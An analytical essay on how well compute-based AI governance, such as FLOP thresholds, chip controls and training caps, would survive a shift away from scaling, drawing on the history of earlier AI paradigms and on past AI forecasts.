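# How robust are compute-centric AI safety strategies to a shift away from scaling?

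## What compute-centric safety strategies assume

Compute means the calculations used to build or run an artificial intelligence (AI) system, and the chips that perform them. Much of the planning for safe advanced AI depends on it. European Union law puts extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set number of calculations to train, the United States restricts which countries may buy the most powerful AI chips, and some proposals would forbid training runs above a certain size. These compute-centric strategies work only if dangerous AI needs a great deal of compute, or if outsiders can judge roughly how dangerous a system is from the amount of compute it uses. Both conditions hold for the way companies build AI now, but they may not hold if that changes.

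### Compute, training and scaling laws

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP count the total operations performed, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the A100, a data-centre chip from the American company NVIDIA that can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the size at which the EU's extra duties begin, would occupy more than 5,000 such chips for ten weeks. Real chips spend much of their time below full speed, so an actual run would need more chips or more time.

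Developers build today's leading models in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of text or other data by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. This is usually followed by reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards successful behaviour, such as a correct proof or a program that runs. Training compute is the total FLOP over all these stages, but the law-journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that most published estimates count only the final pretraining run. Inference compute is what the finished model uses when it answers. One answer takes far less compute than training, but a popular model gives so many answers that their total can exceed its training compute by several powers of ten.

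Scaling means improving AI mainly by using more training compute, data and parameters. Companies have spent billions on it because the returns are unusually predictable. As training compute rises, a model's loss, its average error in predicting text outside its training data, falls along a smooth curve. Researchers call that regularity a scaling law, and one common form of it is a power law with a floor:

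L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C the training compute in FLOP, and E the error that no amount of compute would remove. A and α are constants that researchers fit to past runs. The exponent α is small. If it were 0.05, ten times the compute would remove about 11% of the removable error, and a hundred times the compute about 21%. Steady improvement has therefore taken exponential growth in compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that training compute for notable models grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years.

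The constants hold only for a given design and training method. Better methods or data lower the curve, so the same result takes less compute. This reduction is called algorithmic progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates it by comparing models' scores on a capability index with the compute used to train them. The index combines many benchmarks into a single score.

### Why policymakers chose compute

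A government could in principle regulate any of the inputs to an AI system, which include compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest to govern, mostly for physical reasons. Large-scale compute is detectable because a leading training run needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that may cover several football fields. A cluster of 20,000 NVIDIA H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. The data centre needs permits and a power supply, and it usually shows up on satellite images. Compute is also excludable, since a chip can serve only one user's calculation at a time and whoever holds it can shut others out. Nobody can control access to a published algorithm in this way. The American government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed.

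Chips are also quantifiable. An inspector can count them and look up their speed, whereas nobody has a good unit for a research team's talent. Very few firms can make them. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Taiwan's TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and NVIDIA held over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors. A government that controls a few points in this supply chain can monitor who is able to build what, direct compute toward work it favours, and withhold it from anyone who breaks the rules.

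Several of the nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, a developer with an obvious interest in the rules. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues' short summary of the work, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, calls suspicion about this "healthy", though the facts about chips and factories do not depend on who reports them. A bigger gap is that governments may be able to govern compute because it is detectable, excludable and so on, but it doesn't follow that this would let them govern dangerous AI. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that compute governance works better when a given capability takes a large amount of compute, when each unit of compute is expensive, and when using a lot of it requires a large data centre. They expect better algorithms, cheaper chips and training runs split across several sites to weaken all of these conditions over time.

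### Four assumptions

Getting from governable chips to governable danger takes further premises, and each strategy relies on its own mix of them.

The *need* assumption is that creating a dangerous capability takes a lot of compute. Some specialised systems are already exceptions. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes at a superhuman level, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4-class language models took. The assumption also applies only to creating a capability. Running one copy of a finished model takes comparatively few chips, so people who could never have paid for the training can gain the capability if the model is stolen or openly released.

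The *tracking* assumption is that measured compute rises and falls with danger. It differs from the need assumption because, even if every dangerous system required 10²⁵ FLOP, compute might not indicate which systems above that line are the most dangerous. Heim and Koessler break tracking into three correlations, between compute and loss, loss and capability, and capability and risk. Only the first is firm. Capability can jump while loss falls smoothly. For example, early versions of the language model GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, but for many dangerous tasks only complete success matters. Risk also depends on much besides capability, including who wants to misuse a system and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute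 is a "very crude proxy", good enough to select models for closer inspection but not to determine what safeguards they need.

The *visibility* assumption is that outsiders can find large concentrations of compute and learn what they are used for. Finding a data center is easier than learning its use, because satellite images don't show whether it is training an AI model, running a weather model or hosting a shopping site. Regulators therefore also need reports from the operators, which raise privacy and trade secrecy problems.

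The *resemblance* assumption is that dangerous systems will be large pretrained networks like the current ones. Alignment methods, which developers use to make a system pursue the aims they intend, depend on it most, because researchers have developed many of them on such networks. The assumption has good support today. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the field's many methods are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. If so, whoever can measure and shape that predictor can do the same to the main source of capability. Regulators made a similar assumption. According to Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, nearly every major frontier AI rule then in force or in draft relied on the belief that bigger pretraining runs drive progress.

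### Three kinds of shift

A change in how companies build AI could strain these assumptions in quite different ways, depending on what happens to the scaling curve.

With *steady efficiency gains*, the same broad methods need less compute each year to reach a given capability, while the curve relating compute to capability keeps its general shape. In image recognition, for example, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a fixed accuracy on a standard test about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. A fixed number of FLOP therefore yields more capability over time, and a compute threshold that once separated the strongest models from the rest eventually stops doing so.

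*Reallocated compute* means that compute still matters but moves from pretraining to reinforcement learning, inference or experiments. OpenAI's o1, announced in 2024, is the standard example, since its mathematics scores rose when it spent more compute on reasoning before answering. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb that each order of magnitude of extra inference compute is worth about 0.7 orders of magnitude of extra pretraining compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference might then perform like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. Ord adds that many techniques plateau well before that much inference, though developers were quickly pushing the plateaus back.

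This kind of shift is well under way. In 2024 Heim and Koessler could recommend leaving later training stages out of the compute count, partly because fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute as pretraining. Since April 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate, the best score on its capability index has grown almost twice as fast as before. The acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, though that doesn't prove they caused it. But the rules still focus on training, and *Beyond Training* (2026) describes current compute governance as "a governance of training". Inference is also less visible than training, because a company can spread it over many sites, while a training run benefits greatly from having its chips in one place.

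A paradigm is the approach that most leading AI work follows at a given time. In a *low-compute paradigm*, a different method reaches dangerous capability with far less total compute. Any example has to be hypothetical, such as a program that learns to break into computer networks from a few thousand cases, on one rack of ordinary servers. AlphaFold 2 does not qualify, because it is a neural network from within the current paradigm and does only one thing. A year of rapid efficiency gains, however large, does not qualify either if the old scaling curve still describes the results. The distinction is blurry in practice, and observers might not know for some time whether a new method belongs to the current paradigm or a new one. Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual, which can be tested against the history of the field.

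Compute can still matter after a capability comes to need less of it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of any gain in efficiency. The access effect lets more people reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect lets everyone get more out of the compute they already have. Suppose a new method makes training ten times as efficient. A small laboratory with 10²³ FLOP can now build what used to take 10²⁴, and a large company with 10²⁶ can build what would have taken 10²⁷. The company still has a thousand times as much effective compute as the laboratory. Its lead may even grow, since many algorithmic improvements do little at small scale and more at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers,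 in which one design change cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵.

The argument depends on conditions that a low-compute paradigm might not meet. Pilz and colleagues assume that everyone has the new method, but a small group that found one and kept it secret would be the only one to benefit. They also note that followers can catch up if useful performance has a ceiling, and a new method might not improve with compute at all. The argument also depends on what makes a system dangerous. If the threat comes from whoever has the strongest AI, the large investors remain the ones to watch. If it comes from anyone whose AI reaches a fixed level of capability, such as being able to design a pathogen, the access effect matters most, and the leaders' advantage helps only if they use their lead time to build defences.

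### Which strategies need which assumptions

Compute-centric strategies rest on different assumptions. A legal threshold attaches duties to a FLOP count that developers calculate themselves, so it depends on visible compute mainly for checking their figures. A cap that forbids training above some number of FLOP also depends on detecting people who hide their training runs. The numbers for both come from experience with pretrained networks. Chip controls assume only that people with fewer chips can do less, whatever method they use, so they don't need a FLOP count to indicate danger.

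Capability triggers impose limits based on what a model can do. They drop the tracking assumption, but someone still has to know which models to test, and in practice that has meant looking at the few developers with the most compute. Some versions also assume pretraining. Pachocki wants developers to compare models by loss. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, cautions in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on later reinforcement learning.

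Company triggers apply to a developer as a whole, based on its size or how it uses its chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log and disclose the share of their compute that goes into making AI more capable. In its example, slowing down means cutting that share from 66% to 20%. Such a scheme has to define which research counts. The definition in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) treats work that uses little compute as negligible, so it applies the need assumption to research.

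In the table, "yes" means the strategy fails at its main purpose without the assumption, and "partly" means only some of its versions or functions depend on the assumption.

| Strategy | Need: dangerous capability takes much compute | Tracking: measured compute follows danger | Visibility: outsiders can see large compute | Resemblance: systems are large pretrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
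| Legal thresholds | yes | yes | partly | partly |
| Chip controls | yes | partly | yes | no |
| Training caps | yes | yes | yes | partly |
| Capability triggers | partly | no | partly | partly |
| Company and research-activity triggers | yes | partly | yes | no |
| Alignment methods | no | no | no | yes |

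## How AI changed its dominant approach before

The dominant approach in AI has changed several times, and how such changes happen partly determines how badly another would disrupt compute-centric safety strategies. Since the 1950s, most leading work has moved from hand-written logic to hand-coded expert knowledge, then to statistics, and then to the neural networks that current safety plans assume. Researchers in each period had their own idea of what intelligence consists of and which resource was scarcest, and that resource was not always compute.

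### Symbolic AI

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon used their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, to set out the theory behind two decades of AI research. The lecture describes a "physical symbol system", a machine that stores symbols, combines them into larger expressions, and runs processes that create, change, copy and destroy those expressions. For example, a program might hold "Socrates is a man" and "all men are mortal" and add "Socrates is mortal". Newell and Simon proposed that such systems have "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". By "necessary" they meant that anything with general intelligence, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. By "sufficient" they meant that people can organise any large enough symbol system to be generally intelligent. They offered this as an empirical hypothesis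 that might be false. Whether today's neural networks refute the "necessary" half depends on whether the patterns inside them count as symbols.

On this view, solving a problem means searching through possible expressions for one that meets the goal, and the number of possibilities grows very fast. If every step of a proof offers ten options, a twelve-step proof is one of a trillion candidates, and a computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further. Newell and Simon called this the combinatorial explosion of search. Their remedy was heuristics, rules of thumb for choosing which branches to try. Computing time was therefore the scarce resource, and researchers mostly looked for ways to need less of it.

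### Expert systems

The most successful way to reduce search was to give programs more knowledge. An expert system relies mainly on a specialist's knowledge of one field, which programmers write as if-then rules. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, used several hundred such rules to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. XCON, originally named R1, chose and arranged the parts of computer systems for the Digital Equipment Corporation, which had failed to write a conventional program for the job. In *R1*, McDermott (1980) contrasts the program's method with generate-and-test, in which a program tries one candidate after another until something works. R1 matched its rules against the customer's order and built a single acceptable configuration directly.

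XCON went into service in 1981. According to Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, it eventually configured almost every Digital system and saved the company $25 million a year, a figure that presumably came from Digital itself. XCON needed little computation per problem, yet it did commercially useful work that general search had not done. This went against the usual trend toward methods that use more computation.

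The scarce resource was now human experts' time. Somebody had to interview them, turn their habits into rules, and revise the rules whenever the products changed. KubeDojo's *The Second AI Winter*, an online history, identifies this work as the limiting step through the mid-1980s. Faster computers did not reduce it. In 1987 and 1988, the four software companies that had led the American expert-systems business all lost money and cut staff.

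Insiders led the move to expert systems, probably because they could keep their programming languages, their machines and most of their training. Even so, about fifteen years passed between the start of DENDRAL, a Stanford program for identifying molecules, in 1965 and the first daily use of XCON.

### Statistical learning

Speech recognition is the best-documented case of the next change. Most researchers in the 1970s treated it as a job for an expert system, according to Soniox's *A brief history of speech recognition*, and tried to write down what linguists know about sounds and grammar. Frederick Jelinek, who led a group at IBM from 1972, asked instead which words were most probable given the recording:

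best W = the W that maximises P(A | W) × P(W)

Here A is the recorded sound and W is a candidate sequence of words. The first factor is the probability that a person saying W would produce A. The group calculated it with a hidden Markov model, which assumes that speech passes through a series of unobserved states, each producing different sounds with certain probabilities. The second factor is the probability of W, which IBM estimated by counting three-word sequences in text. "Ice cream" is far more common than "I scream" after "a bowl of", so a recogniser with these counts can choose "ice cream" without any rules of grammar.

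This approach treats intelligence as a matter of good probability estimates, and the scarce resource is the data behind them. The models worked better than the rules, though hardly anyone believed that they described language properly. IT History Society's *Frederick Jelinek* repeats a verdict that the three-word model was obviously "hopelessly impoverished". According to a comment in Language Log's *Obituary for Fred Jelinek at Computational Linguistics* (2010), Jelinek's own favourite adjective for such models was "moronic".

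According to ETHW's *The Hidden Markov Model*, hidden Markov models stayed within IBM and Carnegie Mellon until the end of the 1970s and spread after a course of invited lectures in 1980. In 1987, fifteen years after Jelinek took charge at IBM, Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx became the first system to recognise speech from people it had no recordings of. The approach eventually ran short of data. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows eight trillion three-word sequences, almost all of which never occur in any collection of text. Each further word of context multiplies that number by 20,000, so designers had to keep the context short. They also had to choose by hand which features of the sound to measure.

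### Deep learning

A deep network learns those features itself. It passes data through many layers, and the programmer specifies little beyond how the layers connect. The main algorithm, backpropagation, starts from the error in the output, works backward to calculate how much each parameter contributed, and adjusts every parameter slightly. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, traces backpropagation to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988. The best-known paper on it appeared in 1986. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern detector all over an image, date from 1982, and researchers first trained them with backpropagation in 1989. According to Hooker, deep networks took about three decades to gain wide acceptance.

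Hooker blames hardware for much of the delay. Training a network is mostly matrix multiplication, but the ordinary processors of the time worked through instructions one by one and fetched data through a single channel to memory. Graphics processing units (GPUs), developed for video games and film graphics, can do many simple multiplications at once. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to classify cats. A year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

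In 2012 a result in the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories, converted the field to neural networks. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, entered a convolutional network now known as AlexNet. Its top-5 error was 15.3%, meaning that the right category was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the photographs. The runner-up's top-5 error was 26.2%. The team had trained AlexNet on 1.2 million images in under a week, using two consumer NVIDIA graphics cards that sold for about $500 each.

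Training AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. One pass through the network takes about 1.4 billion operations per image, learning from the image takes about three times as many, and training ran for ninety rounds through 1.2 million images. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is twenty million times higher. No rule with a threshold anywhere near today's would have applied to AlexNet. But an approach that starts with little compute can later use far more, and models built with the same broad method crossed the EU's threshold about a decade later.

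The transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, changed the structure of the network but kept the rest of deep learning. Earlier language networks read one word after another, while a transformer processes all the words of a training passage at once, which suits GPUs very well. Its central operation, attention, was about three years old at the time, and transformers replaced earlier designs within a few more years. So changes within an approach can happen much faster than changes from one approach to another. Deep learning itself has not stalled, and its scarce resource is compute.

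### Lisp machines, the Fifth Generation and Cyc

Several organisations had meanwhile built themselves around symbolic AI. Lisp, the main AI programming language in the United States, ran badly on ordinary computers around 1980, and computers were scarce. *Symbolics Lisp machines*, an insider's account, describes fifteen researchers at MIT's AI laboratory sharing one machine with two megabytes of memory. Engineers at the laboratory designed a computer whose circuits handled Lisp directly. One short test program took up 160 bits on this machine and 576 on the PDP-10, the standard alternative. Symbolics, founded in 1980 mostly by people who left the laboratory to start it, became the leading seller of such machines.

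*Symbolics, Inc*, by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, reports that the company's product revenue fell from $101.6 million in fiscal 1986 to $82.1 million in 1987 and $55.6 million in 1988. By 1988 its main series cost between $36,000 and $125,000, while a general-purpose workstation from Sun Microsystems started at $14,000 and ran Lisp well enough for development. Graylin and colleagues also blame poor management, late deliveries and the end of missile-defence funding that had paid for many customers' expert systems. Investors made things worse by forcing Symbolics to delay or cut a cheaper chip and to drop a project to run its software on Intel processors. Symbolics went bankrupt a few years later.

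Customers left Lisp machines because they could run the same language and programs on a cheaper computer. Neural networks had almost nothing to do with it. Suppose a government in 1985 had tried to control AI by licensing Lisp machines, reasonably enough, since much serious AI work ran on them. By 1990 people could have run the same programs on unlicensed Suns, and the research that led to AlexNet would never have needed a licence. Rules written for today's AI chips could fail in the same way, though the risk is probably smaller. A Lisp machine mainly helped programs written in one language, whereas a GPU speeds up any method made largely of parallel arithmetic. The rules would still fail if a new method needed other operations, or if ordinary hardware became good enough.

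Japan's Fifth Generation project, which ran from 1982 to 1992, made a similar bet with public money. *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, published by ICOT, the institute that ran the project, says that logical inference would be the core of future computing. The project therefore adopted logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the machine derives what follows. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. They completed parallel inference machines with about 1,000 processors in total, and ICOT called these machines the most powerful symbol processors in the world.

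Hardly anyone wanted the computers developed by Japan's Fifth Generation project. In *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, Watkins reproduces a June 1992 New York Times story reporting that the project had missed many of its goals and that the government would give the software away. Tech Monitor reported that most of the participating companies had built only one-off prototypes. The software was of little use until someone paid to convert it for commercial machines.

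Outside experts who assessed the project that month were kinder, though some had ties to it. Tick, a former visiting researcher there, praised the project in *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) for training a generation of computer scientists, and noted that most foreign assessors saw its uncompetitive hardware as the main failure. The hardware was uncompetitive for much the same reason as at Symbolics. Bibel explains in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992) that by the time a specialised machine is ready, general-purpose ones have improved enough to make up for their lack of specialisation. Bibel was still convinced that dedicated logic machines would prove crucial in the end.

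Treleaven (1992), in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, defends the project's choice of logic by arguing that there was no alternative in 1982, when neural networks were "a good seven years away". That would make them ready in about 1989, but they took another 23 years to win ImageNet. Treleaven also observed that the plan for Japan's next programme was almost identical to the old one, with "logic" changed to "neural networks". If so, the planners had identified the eventual winner two decades early, which suggests that knowing the right direction is of limited use without the hardware and data to follow it.

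The Fifth Generation also prompted a group of American companies to form a research consortium in Texas, where Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984. Lenat (1995) describes Cyc as an expert system whose field is everyday life. Its staff entered facts too obvious to appear in textbooks, such as that people have to be awake to eat, or that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. Liu, in *Cyc*, reports that the project took $200 million and 2,000 person-years to produce 30 million rules over forty years. At less than $7 a rule, the knowledge was not especially expensive. But Liu finds no evidence that it produced general intelligence, and adds that the company's secrecy makes this hard to judge.

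Cyc kept operating after neural networks took over. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a new company that was selling Cyc's knowledge base and using it to help the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) proposes combining Cyc's kind of reasoning with language models, because a reader can check each step of a formal deduction and see where it came from. An organisation can evidently survive for decades after its field adopts a different approach, and so could a regulator whose rules describe an older kind of AI.

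### "The Bitter Lesson" and "The Hardware Lottery"

In the best-known attempt to find a pattern in this history, *The Bitter Lesson*, reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton (2019) argues that general methods that use growing computation eventually win by a large margin. Researchers usually work as if the compute available to them were fixed. Building in human knowledge is then one of the few ways to improve a system, and it does help for a while. But compute keeps getting cheaper, and far more of it becomes available over a period only slightly longer than a typical project. Search and learning can use the extra compute, whereas hand-built knowledge can't and often gets in the way.

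Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech and vision. When a program based on massive search beat the world chess champion in 1997, most computer-chess researchers were dismayed, because they had spent their careers on methods that drew on human understanding of the game.

Statistical speech recognition, deep learning and Cyc all fit the lesson well. XCON fits less well, since hand-written knowledge beat general search there for years. Sutton can reply that knowledge always helps in the short term, but he doesn't specify how long the long run is, so it is hard to say what would count against the claim. The Fifth Generation fits even less well. Logical inference is a general method, automated theorem proving is a form of search, and the project supplied plenty of parallel hardware, yet it lost, perhaps because it still relied on hand-written knowledge. Even so, someone who accepted Sutton's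 lesson in 1982 would have had trouble telling which general method to back. AlexNet also had some human knowledge built in, because convolution treats a pattern as meaning the same thing wherever it appears in a picture. Sutton acknowledges this exception.

If Sutton is right, the next approach will also benefit from more compute, and whoever has the most compute will probably still have the strongest systems. But a particular dangerous capability could still become cheap through what Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, a possibility that Sutton's lesson barely addresses.

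Hooker explains the same history differently, as a hardware lottery, in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Neural networks lost for decades because processors suited other work, then won when researchers reused gaming chips, which Hooker calls a "fluke". Lisp and Prolog may likewise have contributed to symbolic AI's long popularity, because they made logic easy to write and neural networks cumbersome. Hooker's more recent example is the capsule network, a design meant to help vision systems cope with rotated objects. Its operations run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips built for matrix multiplication. A better method than the current one might therefore already exist but appear to fail because it runs badly on today's chips.

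Hooker admits that this is hard to test, since nobody can rerun the 1990s with GPUs. The cases above give the idea mixed support. Engineers in the 1980s built special machines for logic, but logic still lost to neural networks, which ran on chips designed for other purposes. Suitable hardware may therefore be necessary, but it is not enough. Researchers can also influence what manufacturers build, as *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out. That influence now tends to favour the dominant approach. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips tuned to transformers could lock the field into them and leave no efficient hardware for alternatives such as text diffusion, which produces a passage by refining it repeatedly.

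Events so far have favored Sutton over Hooker on whether scaling would keep working. In 2020 Hooker compared pursuing human-level intelligence through ever larger networks to building "a ladder to the moon", and cited GPT-3's training cost of at least $12 million. Companies have since spent billions, and the models have kept improving, though another approach might have done better with the same money.

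Hooker's account suggests that how much warning governments get of a shift away from scaling may depend on the hardware the next approach needs. A new generation of chips typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to produce. If the next approach needs new hardware, governments may get some warning, and manufacturers they already watch may make it. If it runs well on existing GPUs or ordinary processors, as Lisp turned out to do on Sun's workstations, there may be no such warning.

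### The limits of four cases

The number of past changes is debatable. One could count expert systems as a branch of symbolic AI and the transformer as a detail of deep learning, which would leave two changes instead of four. The count affects estimates of whether the next change will lead to methods that use more compute. If k of n past changes did so, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next one will at (k + 1)/(n + 2). With four changes, and the move to expert systems as the exception, the chance is 4/6, or 67%. With two changes and no exception, it is 3/4, or 75%, which still leaves a 25% chance that the next change will not lead to methods that use more compute.

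These percentages are not reliable. The rule treats past changes as independent draws from a process that stays the same, but they all happened in one field while compute was getting exponentially cheaper. If chips stopped getting cheaper, or governments restricted them, methods that need less compute might be favoured. Historians also tend to write about the ideas that succeeded. Backpropagation succeeded after decades, but plenty of other ideas have been around just as long and gone nowhere, so knowing that a successor usually exists in the literature beforehand gives little help in identifying it.

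The cases are better evidence about what is possible. A well-funded approach can lose its lead, and researchers can demonstrate its successor on hardware that a student could buy. However, none of the cases involved a low-compute paradigm in the sense that matters here. XCON comes closest, but it could do only one job.

These cases also bear on Heim and Koessler's expectation that any weakening of the link between compute and risk would be gradual. Statistical speech recognition took fifteen years to become established, and AlexNet's successors took about a decade to reach the scale that regulators now care about. Performance on a particular task can improve much faster. The best ImageNet entry of 2012 beat its nearest rival by almost eleven percentage points, using a method that most of the field had ignored the year before.

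## How forecasts tied to the leading approach performed

Most forecasts that give a date for advanced AI have assumed that the leading approach at the time would eventually produce it. In the symbolic era, this assumption led people to expect far too much too soon. In the deep-learning era, people who doubted the leading approach have mostly expected too little, as have many who trusted it but extrapolated cautiously. Compute-centric safety strategies rest on a similar forecast that scaling will still be the leading approach when AI becomes dangerous.

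### Symbolic AI and expert systems

Herbert Simon made the best-known early predictions in a 1957 talk, which he and Allen Newell published the next year. Within ten years, Simon said, a computer would be the world's chess champion and would write music that critics found aesthetically valuable. A computer beat the world chess champion thirty years after that deadline. The music prediction is harder to judge because Simon didn't say which critics would have to find the music valuable.

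The reason chess seemed so important matters more than the date. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed early AI forecasts for a foundation, quotes a history in which the field's founders believed that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding the core of human intellect. The search program that won in 1997 was of no use outside chess. The prediction came true, but the win did not have the significance the forecasters had expected.

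Simon also famously predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Writers usually date the claim to 1965, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960 and finds it milder in context. Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in face-to-face service and in jobs with rough surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment. His prediction about what machines would be technically able to do still failed by a wide margin.

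Other forecasters revised their dates. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would begin designing ever better machines in 1978, but by 1970 he had changed his estimate to 1994, give or take ten years. The most extravagant quotation of the period, a promise of machines with average human intelligence in three to eight years, attributed to Marvin Minsky, is probably unreliable. It comes from a 1970 Life magazine article that also called Alan Turing "Ronald", and Minsky denied saying it.

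| Date | Forecast or bet | Outcome | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon: a computer becomes chess champion within ten years | Happened in 1997 | Good heuristics would make up for slow computers |
| 1960 | Simon: machines can technically do any human work within twenty years | Had not happened by 1980 | Programs that solved puzzles and proofs would extend to ordinary tasks |
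| 1981 | Japan's Fifth Generation: intelligent computers within ten years | Missed many of its goals by 1992 | Logical inference on parallel hardware would be enough |
| 1984 | Lenat's Cyc: hand-entered common sense supports general intelligence | 30 million rules in forty years, with no evidence of general intelligence | People could write down enough of what everyone knows |

Most of these failures involved the belief that people would have to put knowledge into the machine and would be able to. In a book excerpt published by Fortune (2026), Robert Wright recalls assuming in 1983 that programmers would need to deliberately build the link between words and meanings into a computer. Language models start with nothing like a dictionary and acquire that link by learning to predict text.

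Some early researchers also badly underestimated how much compute they would need. In 1961 Minsky thought it possible, though doubtful, that the IBM 704 needed only more memory to match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. Muehlhauser notes that a 2015 smartphone is 2.9 million times faster than that machine.

Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement about expert systems in the early 1980s was mostly about narrow, profitable programs, and the optimists were partly right about those, as XCON showed. AI researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984, near the peak of the boom, to warn colleagues against repeating the promises of the 1960s.

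### The early doubters

Simon and Minsky may not have been typical. Most early AI papers didn't mention timing, and people who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. The first known survey, in 1972, asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when computers would show adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. These answers were much more cautious than the famous quotations, though the survey came after several years of disappointing results.

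Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had doubts well before then. At a 1961 panel, Shannon said that recognising patterns or translating languages efficiently might take a different type of computer, in which many components perform each function together and no single component has an easily described job. This is a fair description of a neural network. In 1963 Shannon added that simulating the brain's circuitry was promising in the long run but would probably yield nothing spectacular for a decade or two. Both judgements were right, but neither would have helped anyone predict when AlexNet would arrive, half a century later.

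The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field's methods in a 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. Muehlhauser expected it to be weak but judged it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. But an outsider might not have known whom to believe. Muehlhauser guesses that if he had spent fifteen hours in the 1960s reading and talking to optimists, he could have come to share their views, and that forty hours would probably have brought him closer to Shannon's.

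### Studies of timeline predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the most cited systematic study. It uses a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint where the forecaster gave a range. The dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. About a third of the dates fell 16 to 25 years after the forecast was made, which is soon enough to make the work seem important but too distant to be checked soon. The fifteen predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. The popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death found little support, since only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

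The study's most quoted finding, that experts predict no better than anyone else, is a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traces it to a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, but Armstrong and Sotala thought it recorded whether the forecaster was an expert. As a result, several people, including Ray Kurzweil and Good, appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was an error.

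When Armstrong sorted the forecasters properly, the groups differed. Researchers working specifically on general AI placed 54% of their predictions 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. The sample is small, and the numbers don't show which group was most accurate, but they suggest that people who devote their careers to an approach expect it to succeed sooner, or that people who expect success choose those careers.

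The database is also rather narrow. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in one version came from three sources: the founders of AI, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, and a single series of interviews. In a broader review of long-range forecasts, Open Philanthropy found that most were too vague to score and few included probabilities.

Armstrong and Sotala's more lasting contribution is the distinction between grind and insight. Grind is progress that comes from applying more work and money, and people predict it fairly well. Insight is an unexpected new idea, and nobody has a good way to predict when one will come. Forecasters who expect AI to arrive when computers reach a certain speed are treating the whole problem as grind. They may be right, but they need to argue for it, and Armstrong and Sotala found that many didn't.

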